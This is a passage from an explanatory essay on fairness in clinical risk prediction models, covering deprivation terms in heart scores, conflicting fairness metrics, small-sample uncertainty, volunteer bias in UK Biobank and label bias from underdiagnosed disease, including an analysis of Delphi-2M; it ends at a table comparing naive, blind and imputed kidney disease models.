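### Testing scores with and without deprivation

The best direct evidence for including deprivation comes from a study that used it as a test variable. Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, tested three heart scores on 15,506 members of Generation Scotland, a family-based volunteer cohort. They grouped participants by the Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation, using national cut points. ASSIGN, the score used in Scotland, includes that index as a predictor. SCORE2 and the Pooled Cohort Equations, an older American score, include no measure of deprivation.

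The researchers first reset each score's overall level to fit the cohort, so a score that was simply too high for everyone would not distort the comparison. These were the ten-year risks:

| | Most deprived fifth: predicted | Observed | Least deprived fifth: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE2 | 4.63% | 6.43% | 4.72% | 3.97% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 4.66% | 6.69% | 4.85% | 4.22% |
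| ASSIGN | 8.39% | 9.13% | 6.45% | 6.21% |

(ASSIGN counts more kinds of heart disease, which is why its figures are higher.)

SCORE2 gave the most and least deprived participants almost the same average risk, but the most deprived had about 1.6 times as much disease. They were far more likely to smoke (30.1% against 8.5%) but were younger, differences that roughly cancelled out in the score. Each score ranked people about equally well in every group, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed the mismatch between predicted risk and actual disease.

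ASSIGN did much better. It still predicted slightly too little disease in the most deprived group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With only 1,808 people in that group, the test could easily have missed a moderate error. ASSIGN also differs from the other scores by including family history and being built for Scotland, so Kimenai and colleagues tried adding the deprivation index to models with each score's own predictors. They report that it contributed significantly for men. This is a little odd because deprivation matters more for women in QRISK3, but a cohort this size has few events among women to learn from.

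### The case for including it

The scores without deprivation underestimated risk in poor areas enough to affect treatment. Including it moves treatment towards people more likely to have a heart attack, and away from people in affluent areas whose risk is lower than their blood pressure and cholesterol alone would indicate.

It is less clear why an area score should add anything once a model has those measurements. *Author's response*, a letter in the *British Journal of General Practice*, suggests that deprivation stands in for risk factors missing from the older Framingham score, possibly including diet. Another possibility is that poorer people's blood pressure and cholesterol get worse after the doctor measures them. However, an American study, *Do changes in traditional coronary heart disease risk factors over time explain the association between socio-economic status and coronary heart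 disease?*, found that later changes in these risk factors explained little of poorer people's extra risk of heart disease.

An alternative is to measure the missing factors, or at least to ask patients about their own circumstances. Kimenai and colleagues cite an American study in which adding personal income and education to the Framingham score eliminated its bias against deprived people. This approach seems right where the information is available. But a general practice already has everyone's postcode, whereas it would have to ask for incomes, which some patients would refuse to give. When that information is missing, a postcode-based measure is still useful, though imperfect.

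### The case against

The most obvious objection to using deprivation as a predictor is that the score describes an area rather than the person whose risk is being predicted. Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, support including deprivation but expect many people's circumstances to differ substantially from those of their area. In UK Biobank, about one in seven participants in the least deprived fifth who reported an income had less than £18,000 a year. QRISK3 would lower the predicted risk of a 60-year-old woman in that position because her neighbours are well off, which could mean she isn't offered a statin.

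Leaving deprivation out would not identify her as poor either, but it would stop her address from lowering her estimated risk. In Australia, doctors can change the cardiovascular risk calculator's postcode-based setting to suit what they know about the patient, according to Healthed's *New CVD risk calculator is out*. This only helps if the doctor knows about the patient's money problems, which some patients will hide. Areas also change, as Kimenai and Shah point out, so somebody has to keep updating the scores.

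The deprivation coefficient may also be too small, particularly in models built on UK Biobank. Suppose people in a deprived area have 1.49 times the hazard of people in an affluent one, but the deprived volunteers have only 80% of their neighbours' hazard. The ratio in the cohort will then be 1.19. If the two areas are eight points apart on the deprivation score, the coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0.022 per point. A model that includes deprivation could therefore still underestimate risk in poor areas.

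In Tamura and colleagues' UK Biobank sample, women in the most deprived quarter developed coronary heart disease at 1.27 times the rate of those in the least deprived quarter, and men at 1.09 times. QRISK3 would give higher ratios at age 55, about 1.5 for women and 1.2 for men, if the two quarters are about seven Townsend points apart, which is a rough guess. Volunteering may explain only some of the difference between the two sets of ratios, because the studies adjusted for different things and Tamura and colleagues excluded people with many existing illnesses.

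A developer can avoid the problem by taking the coefficient from data that cover more than volunteers. QRISK3's comes from the general practice records of 7.89 million patients, whose average Townsend score was slightly above zero. Scotland took a similar approach when updating ASSIGN, which had predicted about twice as much disease as occurred among Generation Scotland's participants. Welsh, Kimenai and Woodward (2025) updated the score using data from Scottish participants in that cohort and UK Biobank. According to NHS Scotland, the update reset the baseline risk but left the coefficients for individual risk factors unchanged.

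This protects the deprivation coefficient, but the baseline risk will still be too low if the volunteers were healthier than ordinary Scottish patients. Scotland also lowered its threshold for high risk from 20% to 10%, according to the Scottish guideline body SIGN, so lower predictions may not reduce the number of people treated.

The coefficient can also be wrong because the model is trained on recorded diagnoses. If a disease is 1.5 times as common among deprived people, but doctors record 60% of their cases and 90% of everyone else's, the recorded rates will be identical (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). The model will estimate that deprivation has no effect, and with a slightly larger gap in recording it would estimate a lower risk in poor areas. Including deprivation in the model could then divert care from the people who most need it.

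Dropping deprivation from the model would not restore the missing diagnoses, and other predictors could absorb the same error. Using outcomes that are hard to miss would help more. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues counted a case if it appeared in general practice, hospital or death records, which catches people who reach hospital without a previous diagnosis. Poorer patients do not always get less care. Kelly and colleagues found that UK Biobank participants in more deprived areas were more likely to receive treatment for high blood pressure and abnormal cholesterol, although people who volunteer for research may be unusually willing to see a doctor.

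The remaining objection is that a deprivation term makes patients responsible for their social conditions. It converts bad housing, low pay and insecure work into part of a patient's risk score, and the usual response is a prescription or advice to live more healthily, although the patient can do little about local unemployment. This is a good reason for doctors to explain which part of the risk the patient could change, but a much weaker reason to leave the term out. A lower predicted risk would not improve anyone's housing, and the patient would lose the offer of a drug that might prevent a heart attack.

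On balance, the case for including deprivation as a predictor is stronger for a score like QRISK3, whose deprivation coefficient comes from a broad population. The developer of a model trained only on UK Biobank should include deprivation provisionally and check the size of its coefficient in outside data.

### The dispute over race

Doctors and researchers have had a similar argument about using race and ethnicity in clinical equations. Like deprivation, these categories group very different people together. They can improve average predictions, and they may stand in for unmeasured causes. But a deprivation term normally raises the predicted risk for a disadvantaged group, whereas an ethnicity term can lower it.

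QRISK3 includes both deprivation and ethnicity. Its ethnicity terms multiply the hazard by 1.76 for Pakistani women and by 0.67 for Black African women, compared with women whose ethnicity is White or unrecorded. If the 60-year-old woman with a Townsend score of 5 were Black African instead of White, her predicted risk would fall from 10.2% to 7.0%, almost cancelling the effect of living in the more deprived area. The lower figure is right if Black African women really have that much less heart disease, but if doctors miss more of their cases, using it could keep them from getting treatment.

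The American PREVENT equations dropped race as a predictor and added a deprivation index based on zip codes. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that the equations reduced statin eligibility disproportionately among Black patients. Adding the index lowered predicted risk only for non-Black patients. This narrowed the difference, but Black patients still had the largest relative falls in predicted risk. The paper also notes that in MESA, an American heart study, adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced but did not eliminate the mortality gap between Black and White participants.

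## How to tell whether a model serves groups unequally

Developers testing whether a model works equally well for different groups first have to decide which results should be equal. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, found 62 fairness measures in 41 publications, but only 18 of the measures were designed for health care. Most of the 62 compare a model's AUC, calibration or error rates between groups.

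Equal AUC means the model ranks people equally well within each group. Equal calibration means about 10% of the people given a risk of 10% fall ill, whichever group they belong to. Equal error rates mean that, at a given risk threshold, the model flags the same share of future cases in each group (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags the same share of the people who stay well (its false positive rate).

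All of this sounds desirable, but when a disease is more common in one group than another, a model usually can't achieve it all.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of either 30% or 5%, and both figures are correct. Doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. In group A, 60% of people have the higher risk, compared with 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
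| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged (risk of 30%) | 600, of whom 180 fall ill | 200, of whom 60 fall ill |
| Not flagged (risk of 5%) | 400, of whom 20 fall ill | 800, of whom 40 fall ill |
| Sensitivity | 180 of 200 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 140 of 900 (15.6%) |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses 40% of cases in group B and only 10% in group A. A much larger share of healthy people get a false alarm in group A than in group B. The AUC is slightly higher in group B, so a developer who looked only at AUC would conclude the model works better there.

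This follows from a formula that holds for any group and any threshold:

false positive rate = odds of disease × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who fall ill. Here it is 30% in both groups. The odds of disease are 200 to 800 in group A and 100 to 900 in group B. If the PPV and the sensitivity were both equal across the groups, the false positive rates would have to differ, because the odds of disease differ. All three measures could be equal only if the disease were equally common in both groups or the model never raised a false alarm.

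A clinic could make the sensitivities equal in two ways. It could raise group B's to 90% by also flagging 600 of the 800 people there whose risk is only 5%, which would catch 30 more cases and cause 570 more false alarms. Or it could lower group A's to 60% by no longer flagging a third of the high-risk people there. Critics call this second option levelling down, because 60 more people in group A would fall ill without treatment and nobody in group B would be better off.

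SPARRA, a score used across Scotland, has the same problem. It estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and general practitioners use it to find patients who may need extra care. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) examined it in about 4.3 million people. The score was reasonably well calibrated in all the groups they compared, although missing data made the results for ethnicity hard to interpret. Error rates still differed widely. For instance, among people flagged as high risk, false alarms were more common in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived areas.

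(What Thoma and colleagues call the false negative rate is the share of unflagged people who were admitted anyway. More often the term means the share of cases that a model misses, which is 1 minus the sensitivity. In the example above, the first figure is 5% in both groups and the second is 10% in group A and 40% in group B, so it pays to check which one a study reports.)

Some of the misses in deprived areas, meaning people with a low score who went on to have an emergency admission, were probably unavoidable. External causes such as accidents, assaults and self-harm were unusually common among these admissions, and medical records give little warning of them.

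Thoma and colleagues argue against altering SPARRA to equalise its error rates, because the change would make it worse at predicting admissions overall. If a doctor wants to find the patients most likely to be admitted, the best rule is to apply one threshold to everyone. That seems right as long as the score is calibrated in each group.

### Matching the measure to the decision

A doctor who offers statins at a ten-year risk of 10% most needs predictions near 10% to be accurate in each group. If they are too low for one group, its members miss out on a drug that others with the same risk receive. A clinic that ranks all its patients on one list to allocate 200 scans also needs calibration, because a model can have equal AUCs within groups and still rank one whole group too low.

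Sensitivity matters more to a screening programme that wants to know what share of cancers in deprived areas it will find. If a positive result leads to a biopsy, the programme should also compare false positive rates between groups, because false positives expose healthy people to the risks of the procedure.

Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs between groups only alongside a calibration plot for each group. They advise caution with sensitivity and false positive rates, partly because thresholds are often arbitrary. This objection is weaker when a guideline sets the threshold, as it does for statins. They also question whether equality should be the aim, and suggest a minimum acceptable standard for every group. An AUC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another may be less worrying than 0.70 and 0.60, although the gap is the same.

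Among the 62 measures, only one directly weighs the benefits and harms of the decisions a model leads to. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, define it for each group as:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ / N) × (TP − FP × t / (1 − t))

Here π is the share of the group that would fall ill without treatment, N is the number of people, and TP and FP are the numbers of correct flags and false alarms. t is the threshold, and λ is the share of illness that treatment prevents. At a threshold of 15%, t / (1 − t) is about 0.18, so between five and six false alarms offset one correct flag.

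One study compared the net benefit of a diabetes risk model for different ethnic groups, using data from 477,558 UK Biobank participants. People were referred to a lifestyle programme, assumed to prevent 58% of cases, if the model put their five-year risk of type 2 diabetes at 15% or more. Without the programme, about 620 per 10,000 Asian participants and 199 per 10,000 White participants would develop diabetes. A model that included ethnicity raised the net benefit by 55 per 10,000 for Asian participants and by 7 per 10,000 for White participants. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their gain fell to about 23 per 10,000.

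The benefit was very unequal, which was good because most of it went to the group with the most disease. Referring a random 5% of participants also narrowed the gap between the two groups, but by harming both.

They also assessed lung cancer screening by fifths of the Townsend score. The most deprived fifth gained the most, at 5.0 per 10,000. Choosing who benefits became a dilemma only when they limited scans to a small share of the cohort. When 3% of people could be scanned, thresholds that favoured the most deprived fifth could improve its result by up to 4.2 per 10,000, while lowering the whole cohort's by at most 0.8. Many health services would probably accept that trade-off. The figures depend on the assumed benefit of screening, and they come from volunteers who get lung cancer less often than the general population.

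### An audit of three British risk scores

QRISK3 has two related models, QDiabetes for type 2 diabetes and QStroke for stroke. *Algorithmic Fairness of QPrediction Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction Models* (2025), a preprint, tested all three in UK Biobank. After exclusions, the analysis included 405,855 participants for QRISK3, 458,700 for QDiabetes and 490,471 for QStroke.

All three scores predicted more disease than occurred, as expected in unusually healthy volunteers. The researchers compared false negative rates (the share of cases missed) and true negative rates (the share of healthy people correctly left unflagged) between groups. They counted two groups as equal if their rates were within a margin set in advance. By this standard, the scores performed unequally by ethnicity, education, household income and Townsend score, and only immigration status made no major difference.

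This alone does not show that the scores are badly designed. Heart disease, stroke and diabetes are more common in some of these groups than in others, so even a perfectly calibrated score would probably fail the test. The researchers suggest that including ethnicity and deprivation may have made calibration more consistent across groups. A result of "not equal" can also mean either a gap just outside the margin or a very large one.

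The results for ethnicity fit this explanation. QDiabetes showed the opposite pattern to QRISK3. In Britain, type 2 diabetes is three to five times as common in minority ethnic communities, according to figures cited by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. A larger share of people in those communities will therefore score above any given risk threshold, and QDiabetes will miss a smaller share of their cases. The same may not be true of heart disease.

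A Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and enhancing cardiovascular disease risk prediction with algorithmic fairness* (2024), also tested QRISK3 in UK Biobank but found equitable performance across deprivation groups. The two studies may have used different measures or different margins, which is a good reason to publish each group's rates along with the conclusion.

The thesis did find that QRISK3 was miscalibrated by ethnicity, predicting too little disease among South Asian participants. This is more worrying than unequal error rates because a South Asian patient whose true risk is above 10% may get a prediction below 10%. If South Asian volunteers are healthier than other South Asian people, the score could underestimate risk by even more in general practice. The thesis proposes recalibrating the score separately by sex and ethnicity.

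### A heart model tested on London's patients

Researchers can run a similar test on routine health records, which include people who never volunteered for a study. In *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on general practice records from England. They turned much of each patient's coded data into sentences, such as one saying that the patient is a middle-aged adult with a history of migraine, and combined these with measurements such as blood pressure.

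The model was tested on 144,370 records from London practices that had been held back from development. About 35% of these came from patients who were not White, compared with less than 7% of the records used for development. The AUC in London was 0.736 for men and 0.775 for women, slightly below the 0.744 and 0.782 in the rest of England.

Performance differed between the groups included in those averages. The AUC was lowest among South Asian men, and its confidence interval did not overlap with that for White men. It was also noticeably lower among Black women. Ranking generally became less accurate as deprivation increased, although among men it was somewhat more accurate in the most deprived fifth than in the second most deprived.

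To check whether chance could explain the differences, Liu and colleagues calculated a statistic called I². It starts from Q, which measures how much the groups' results vary compared with their margins of error. If only chance were at work, Q would on average equal the number of groups minus one:

I² = (Q − (number of groups − 1)) / Q

Across five deprivation groups, Q was 24.01 for men, so I² was (24.01 − 4) / 24.01, or 83%. I² was also 83% for women. Across three broad ethnic groups, it was 93% for men and 91% for women.

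An I² of 83% means that chance explains only a small part of the variation between groups, but that variation may still be modest. With four times as many records and the same AUCs, Q would be about four times as large and I² would rise to about 96%, although the model would serve patients no worse than before.

The comparison also covers only how well the transformer ranks patients by risk. The model could predict too little disease in deprived areas, as SCORE2 did in Scotland, or be well calibrated in groups where its AUC is low. A group's AUC may also be lower because its patients are more alike in age or health, which makes them harder to rank.

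### Groups defined by many traits at once

Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can hide unequal performance. Suppose a model finds 70% of cases among both men and women. It could still find 85% among younger women and only 55% among older women, if each age group has half the women's cases.

There are soon too many combinations of age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation for researchers to test each one. Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Ethical Model Calibration*, instead used a program to find the groups to test. They demonstrated the method on 200,000 UK Biobank participants, with a model that predicted HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar.

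The first step was a simple comparison between groups among the 50,000 participants held back for testing. The model's typical error was 24% larger for men than for women, 10% larger for smokers than for non-smokers, and 17% larger for people from more deprived areas than for those from less deprived ones.

Next, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. It reduced the facts about each participant to two numbers, used as coordinates on a map where similar people are close together. A second program divided the map into 50 groups. The model's error varied more between these groups than between men and women or between smokers and non-smokers, and it was higher in some of the 50 groups than in any of the simple categories.

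A larger error for one group may mean only that the outcome is harder to predict for that group. HbA1c varies much more among people with diabetes, so it is harder to predict for them, and the worst-served groups tended to have high HbA1c. Carruthers and colleagues allow for this in principle by comparing each group's result with the best achievable for that group, but in practice nobody knows what the best achievable result is.

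They also tried to repair the model by training it on more examples from the groups with above-median error. The error fell in those groups but rose by about three times as much in the others, and the model became worse overall. Inequality between groups decreased on average, though not consistently across ten runs. They present this only as an illustration of how testing can guide a repair.

The method is most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to look for. A search through 50 groups will turn up some bad results by chance, so researchers should check any group that appears to be served badly in new data. They also need to describe the group in terms a doctor can recognise, such as "older women with high blood pressure who smoke" rather than "Group 22".

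### What fifteen cases can show

In most cohorts, the groups of most concern are also the smallest. The test group for the dementia score ITU-DESC had 775 Black participants. Suppose 15 of them developed dementia, slightly fewer than expected at the cohort's average rate, and the score had an AUC of 0.80 among them. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the score works very well or poorly for Black participants.

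Sensitivity would be just as uncertain. If the score flagged 8 of the 15 cases, the estimate would be 53%, with an interval of about 30% to 75%.

The number of cases matters much more than the number of people. Narrowing the AUC's interval to 0.05 on either side would require about 110 cases in the test, or roughly 4,800 Black participants at the cohort's average rate. UK Biobank has only about 8,000 in total. Cross-validation across the whole cohort would provide about 180 cases and an interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.84. The London records that Liu and colleagues used included about 17,900 from Black patients, with perhaps 1,200 cases of cardiovascular disease if their rates were average.

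Even a small sample can reveal a large gap between groups. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that estimates whether a nodule on a lung scan is cancerous. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of scans without cancer, the model detected 39% of cancers in Black participants (95% interval 23% to 59%) and 69% in White participants (65% to 73%). The gap is probably real, but because the figure for Black participants comes from only 28 scans with cancer, it could be anywhere from about 12 to 48 percentage points.

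A more common mistake is to report that a model is fair because a small test found no significant difference. A test with 15 cases would detect a difference only if the model performed much worse for one group. Matos and colleagues found that most fairness measures come without confidence intervals, which makes this mistake easy to miss.

### Testing only the people who joined

Testing inside a cohort also cannot show how well a model works for people who did not volunteer, however many cases the cohort has. *Effective questionnaire-based prediction models for type 2 diabetes across several ethnicities* reports accurate predictions for every ethnic group in UK Biobank, which is encouraging, but the test covered only the volunteers in each group.

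Suppose UK Biobank invited 10,000 people from very deprived areas and 310 joined, which matches its actual participation rate there. A heart disease model relies so heavily on age that it flags almost nobody under 60. Among the volunteers, 20 people develop heart disease, 15 of whom were over 60 when they joined, so the model finds 75% of cases. The 9,690 people who didn't join were in worse health, and many of them develop heart disease in their fifties, so the model would find only 580 of their 1,160 cases, or 50%.

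| | Cases | Found by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Did not join | 1,160 | 580 | 50% |
| Everyone invited | 1,180 | 595 | 50% |

Suppose a model's sensitivity, the share of cases it finds, is 75% among volunteers from deprived areas but 50% among everyone living there. In affluent areas, where volunteers are more typical of residents, it is 75% among volunteers and 70% among everyone. An audit using only the cohort would show equal sensitivity in deprived and affluent areas, although the real gap is 20 percentage points.

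Matos and colleagues point out that most fairness measures that compare accuracy between groups assume the data reflect the target population. Carruthers and colleagues call their test in UK Biobank conservative, because patients in ordinary clinics probably differ from one another more than the volunteers do. A gap that appears even among volunteers therefore deserves attention, although selective volunteering could have created or exaggerated it. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence, because the people most likely to be badly served often never joined.

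A better test uses records that cover nearly everyone. NordForsk's *Ethical and computational evaluation of fairness in AI models* describes one such project, which will examine disease prediction models across more than 23 million people. Even these records include only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed and recorded.

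## When the recorded diagnosis depends on access to care

A model trained on health records predicts who will be diagnosed, which is not quite the same as who will fall ill. Before a case of kidney disease becomes a code in UK Biobank's data, the patient has to see a doctor, the doctor has to order a test, someone has to enter the right code, and UK Biobank has to obtain the record. Cases go missing at every step. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 30% of people in England and Wales whose test results met the criteria for stage 3 to 5 chronic kidney disease had no code for it.

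Missed cases make a model's predictions too low overall. If doctors miss more cases in some groups than in others, the model also gets the differences between groups wrong, an error known as label bias.

### Equal disease, unequal diagnosis

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have the same risk of a disease. Doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in group A but only 50% in group B, perhaps because people in group B find it harder to get an appointment.

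| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the disease within ten years | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Receive a diagnosis | 800 | 500 |
| Risk the model learns | 8% | 5% |
| Rate of diagnosis in the test records | 8% | 5% |

The model predicts lower risk for group B, and every test against the same kind of records supports that prediction. Of the people in group B with a predicted risk of 5%, 5% are later diagnosed, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. External validation wouldn't reveal the underdiagnosis either if doctors elsewhere miss the same kinds of people.

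The mistake even raises the AUC when models are tested against the recorded diagnoses. A model that used only group membership would score 0.56, because 800 of the 1,300 recorded cases are in group A. A model that correctly gave everyone a risk of 10% would score 0.50, the same as guessing.

If one person from each group had a true risk of 15%, the model would estimate the first person's risk at 12% and the second's at 7.5%. A doctor who offers a drug when the estimated risk is 10% or higher would offer it only to the first.

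Removing group membership from the model doesn't solve the problem. If no other predictor revealed group membership, the model would assign everyone a risk of 6.5%. An auditor would then find that only 5% of group B had a diagnosis and conclude that the model overestimated their risk, when their true risk is 10%. Fairness measures that compare error rates or calibration between groups have the same weakness if they rely on these records.

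### A model of 1,256 diagnoses

Delphi-2M, probably the best-known AI model trained on UK Biobank, learned almost entirely from recorded diagnoses. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built it by adapting GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word from the words before it. Delphi-2M uses a person's diagnoses so far, and the ages at which they occurred, to predict the next diagnosis and when it will occur.

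The possible events are 1,256 diagnoses plus death. The model also takes in sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol consumption, but doesn't predict them. The developers added "no event" markers at random, about one every five years, so that the model could update its predictions for healthy people as they aged.

For each person, Delphi-2M estimates a daily rate, λ, for every possible event. The chance that a particular event comes next is its share of all the rates added together. If the rate stays constant, the chance of the event within a year is:

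1 − e^(−365.25 × λ)

A rate of 0.00003 a day, for example, gives a risk of about 1.1% over a year.

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 participants up to the end of June 2020 and kept another 100,639 for validation. In the validation group, the average AUC for the next diagnosis was 0.76 when they compared people of the same sex and similar age. It fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The model did about as well as established scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but worse than a single blood measurement, HbA1c, for diabetes.

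The developers also tested the model on the 471,057 participants still alive on 1 July 2020. They skipped the year after that date and predicted diagnoses over the following twelve months. The average AUC was 0.69. Most of these people had also been in the training group, so the test showed that the model could predict later events but not that it worked for new people.

The Danish test was more demanding. The developers applied the model, without retraining, to 1.93 million residents of Denmark aged 50 to 80. Danish registers cover the whole population, not just volunteers, and the developers had no data on weight, smoking or drinking. The average AUC was 0.67, a drop of only 0.02. That is impressive under those conditions, and it is good evidence that many of the disease patterns in UK Biobank are real.

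The Danish result is weaker evidence about label bias. The diagnoses came from a hospital register, so an illness that never led to a hospital record would count as absent. If people with poor access to care go undiagnosed in both countries, the model could score well in both and still underestimate their risk. The national average also doesn't separate rich Danes from poor ones, and an AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted rates are too low.

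### Learning how the records were kept

Shmatko and colleagues looked for patterns in Delphi-2M's predictions that came from the way UK Biobank had collected its data. One such pattern arises because every participant was alive when they joined. A woman who died of breast cancer at 45 in 1998 could not volunteer in 2008, but one who survived it could. The data therefore contain no deaths before recruitment, and the early histories of often fatal diseases come only from survivors. Borfitz (2025), in *GPT Model Could Serve as 'Early Warning System' of Disease Risk*, reports that the model tends not to predict that anyone will die before 40. Poorer people tend to die younger, so they probably account for a disproportionate share of the missing deaths.

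This "immortality bias" created a second problem. The recorded death rate jumps from zero on the day people join, when staff also recorded their weight, smoking and drinking. A model could easily learn to associate having these measurements taken with a higher risk of death. To prevent this, the developers shifted the measurement dates at random, by up to 20 years backwards or 40 years forwards. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking and weight in the model.

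The other main distortion comes from missing sources. UK Biobank draws diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practice and hospital records, and cancer and death registries, but not every source is available for every person and period. When a source is missing, the data lack any diagnoses recorded only in that source.

Delphi-2M's predictions reflect these gaps. For diseases found only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had another hospital record than for people without one. Hospitals supply 93% of diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, and the model predicted a rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital data as for people without.

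Part of that difference must be real, since people who have already been in hospital tend to be sicker. But Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete data. If two people were equally ill but one had no hospital records in UK Biobank, Delphi-2M would predict a much lower rate of septicaemia for that person. The prediction would also look correct, because a later hospital diagnosis would be missing too.

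Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the developers, told Borfitz that the model inferred where a diagnosis had come from without being given that information, and that this "actually helps the model to be better at predicting". It does help inside UK Biobank, where the same gaps appear in the training and test data, but Kavaklı and Tek took care to avoid this kind of shortcut in their dementia score.

The model's training data also contain only the first occurrence of each disease, a limitation that the bioinformatician Degui Zhi raised in Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop*. A person with one bout of pneumonia therefore looks the same in the data as a person with five. The date of the first record depends on when a doctor noticed the disease, which may be years after it began.

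Delphi-2M can also generate artificial medical histories, which researchers could share with less risk to privacy. When the developers trained a new version only on these histories, its average AUC was 0.74, about 0.03 lower than the original's. But the artificial histories would probably have the same gaps as the real patients' records, and a model trained on them would learn from incomplete data too.

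### Results by ancestry and deprivation

The developers used participants' ethnic background and Index of Multiple Deprivation to test Delphi-2M but not to train it. They did not use the Townsend index in these tests. The model still predicted lower disease rates for White participants and higher rates for people in more deprived areas, as in UK Biobank's records. It must have picked up these differences from medical histories and habits. Some of the link with deprivation is circular, since the index counts illness. The match with recorded rates is reassuring only if doctors are equally likely to diagnose sick people in every group.

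To compare how well the model ranked people, the developers calculated an AUC for each group and disease, subtracted the average across groups, and divided the result by the standard error:

r = (group's AUC − average AUC) / standard error

They flagged a group if r was too large to be plausibly due to chance after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. A supplementary table lists diseases for which the model may be biased and gives each group's AUC.

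This test would miss many differences between groups. With 5,000 comparisons (1,000 diseases in five groups), r would have to exceed about 4.4 for a difference to be flagged. If the standard error for Black participants were 0.05, their AUC could be 0.20 below the average without being flagged. The developers also had to leave out age and sex bands with fewer than six cases. A random fifth of UK Biobank contains only about 1,600 Black participants, so many diseases would have too few cases to test at all. Warwick Business School has similarly criticised the model, arguing that UK Biobank did not have enough data on diverse ethnic groups for in-depth training or analysis.

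The website Our Narratives reports that Delphi-2M can perform better for some minority ancestry groups, and for people in more deprived settings, than for the White majority. Fitzgerald reportedly attributes this to denser data, since the model has more to learn from where disease is more common. This claim does not appear in the main text of the article, and an advantage in some groups or diseases would not mean the model serves minorities better in general.

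It is plausible, though. People with more illness have longer medical histories, which give the model more information than nearly empty records. (Higher prevalence alone doesn't raise the AUC.) Health may also vary more within these groups, which would make their members easier to rank.

A high AUC in a deprived group could be a sign of unequal access to care, because the model may be ranking people by their contact with doctors. Suppose 1,000 people live in a deprived area and 100 of them have a disease. Half of the residents see a doctor regularly, and the disease is equally common in both halves. Doctors diagnose 45 of the 50 cases among regular patients and 5 of the 50 among everyone else. A model that used only whether someone saw a doctor regularly would have an AUC of 0.71 against the recorded diagnoses, but 0.50, no better than chance, against the disease itself.

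### Estimating the missed cases

In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) try to estimate who has gone undiagnosed by looking at how advanced the disease was when doctors found it. If doctors usually find kidney disease late in a particular group, they probably missed it earlier.

They applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people. The data, which they describe as electronic health records, are the linked records of UK Biobank participants. The correction therefore addresses missed diagnoses among volunteers, but not differences between people who volunteered and those who didn't.

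A hidden Markov model infers a sequence of unseen states from observed data. Here, a person has no kidney disease, early disease or late disease in each six-month period, and cannot return to an earlier stage. The true stage is unknown unless a test reveals it. The model estimates how often people develop the disease, how fast it progresses and how often doctors test for it, using the values that make the recorded tests and diagnoses most likely.

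It estimated that 12.5% of early cases became late in each six-month period, so the early stage lasted four years on average. About 2.5% of people with early disease or no disease were tested in the same period, compared with 58% of those with late disease. In any six months, a typical person with early disease was therefore about five times as likely to get worse as to be tested.

People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of being tested as people without it, and people with high blood pressure had nearly three times the odds. Women had 31% lower odds than men, and people who were not White had 49% higher odds than White participants. Deprived people were also more likely to be tested, with 11% higher odds in the most deprived fifth by Townsend score than in the rest, although the researchers suggest that other illnesses they had not accounted for might explain this.

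Next, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated each person's probability of being diagnosed within five years if doctors had tested everyone as often as a closely watched reference group. They describe this group as White men outside the most deprived fifth who had diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The printed formula has zeros for those three illnesses, which would describe people without them, but the results fit the written description. The researchers kept every recorded diagnosis and added others at random using these probabilities.

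They compared three models. The "naive" model learned from the recorded diagnoses with all the predictors. The "blind" model learned from the same diagnoses without ethnicity, sex or Townsend score. The "imputed" model used all the predictors but learned from the diagnoses with the estimated missing cases added. This table gives the number of cases for every 100 that each model predicted:

| | Most deprived Townsend fifth | Other four fifths |
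|---|---|---|
| Naive | 145 | 153 |
| Blind | 166 | 148 |
| Imputed | 100 | 101 |

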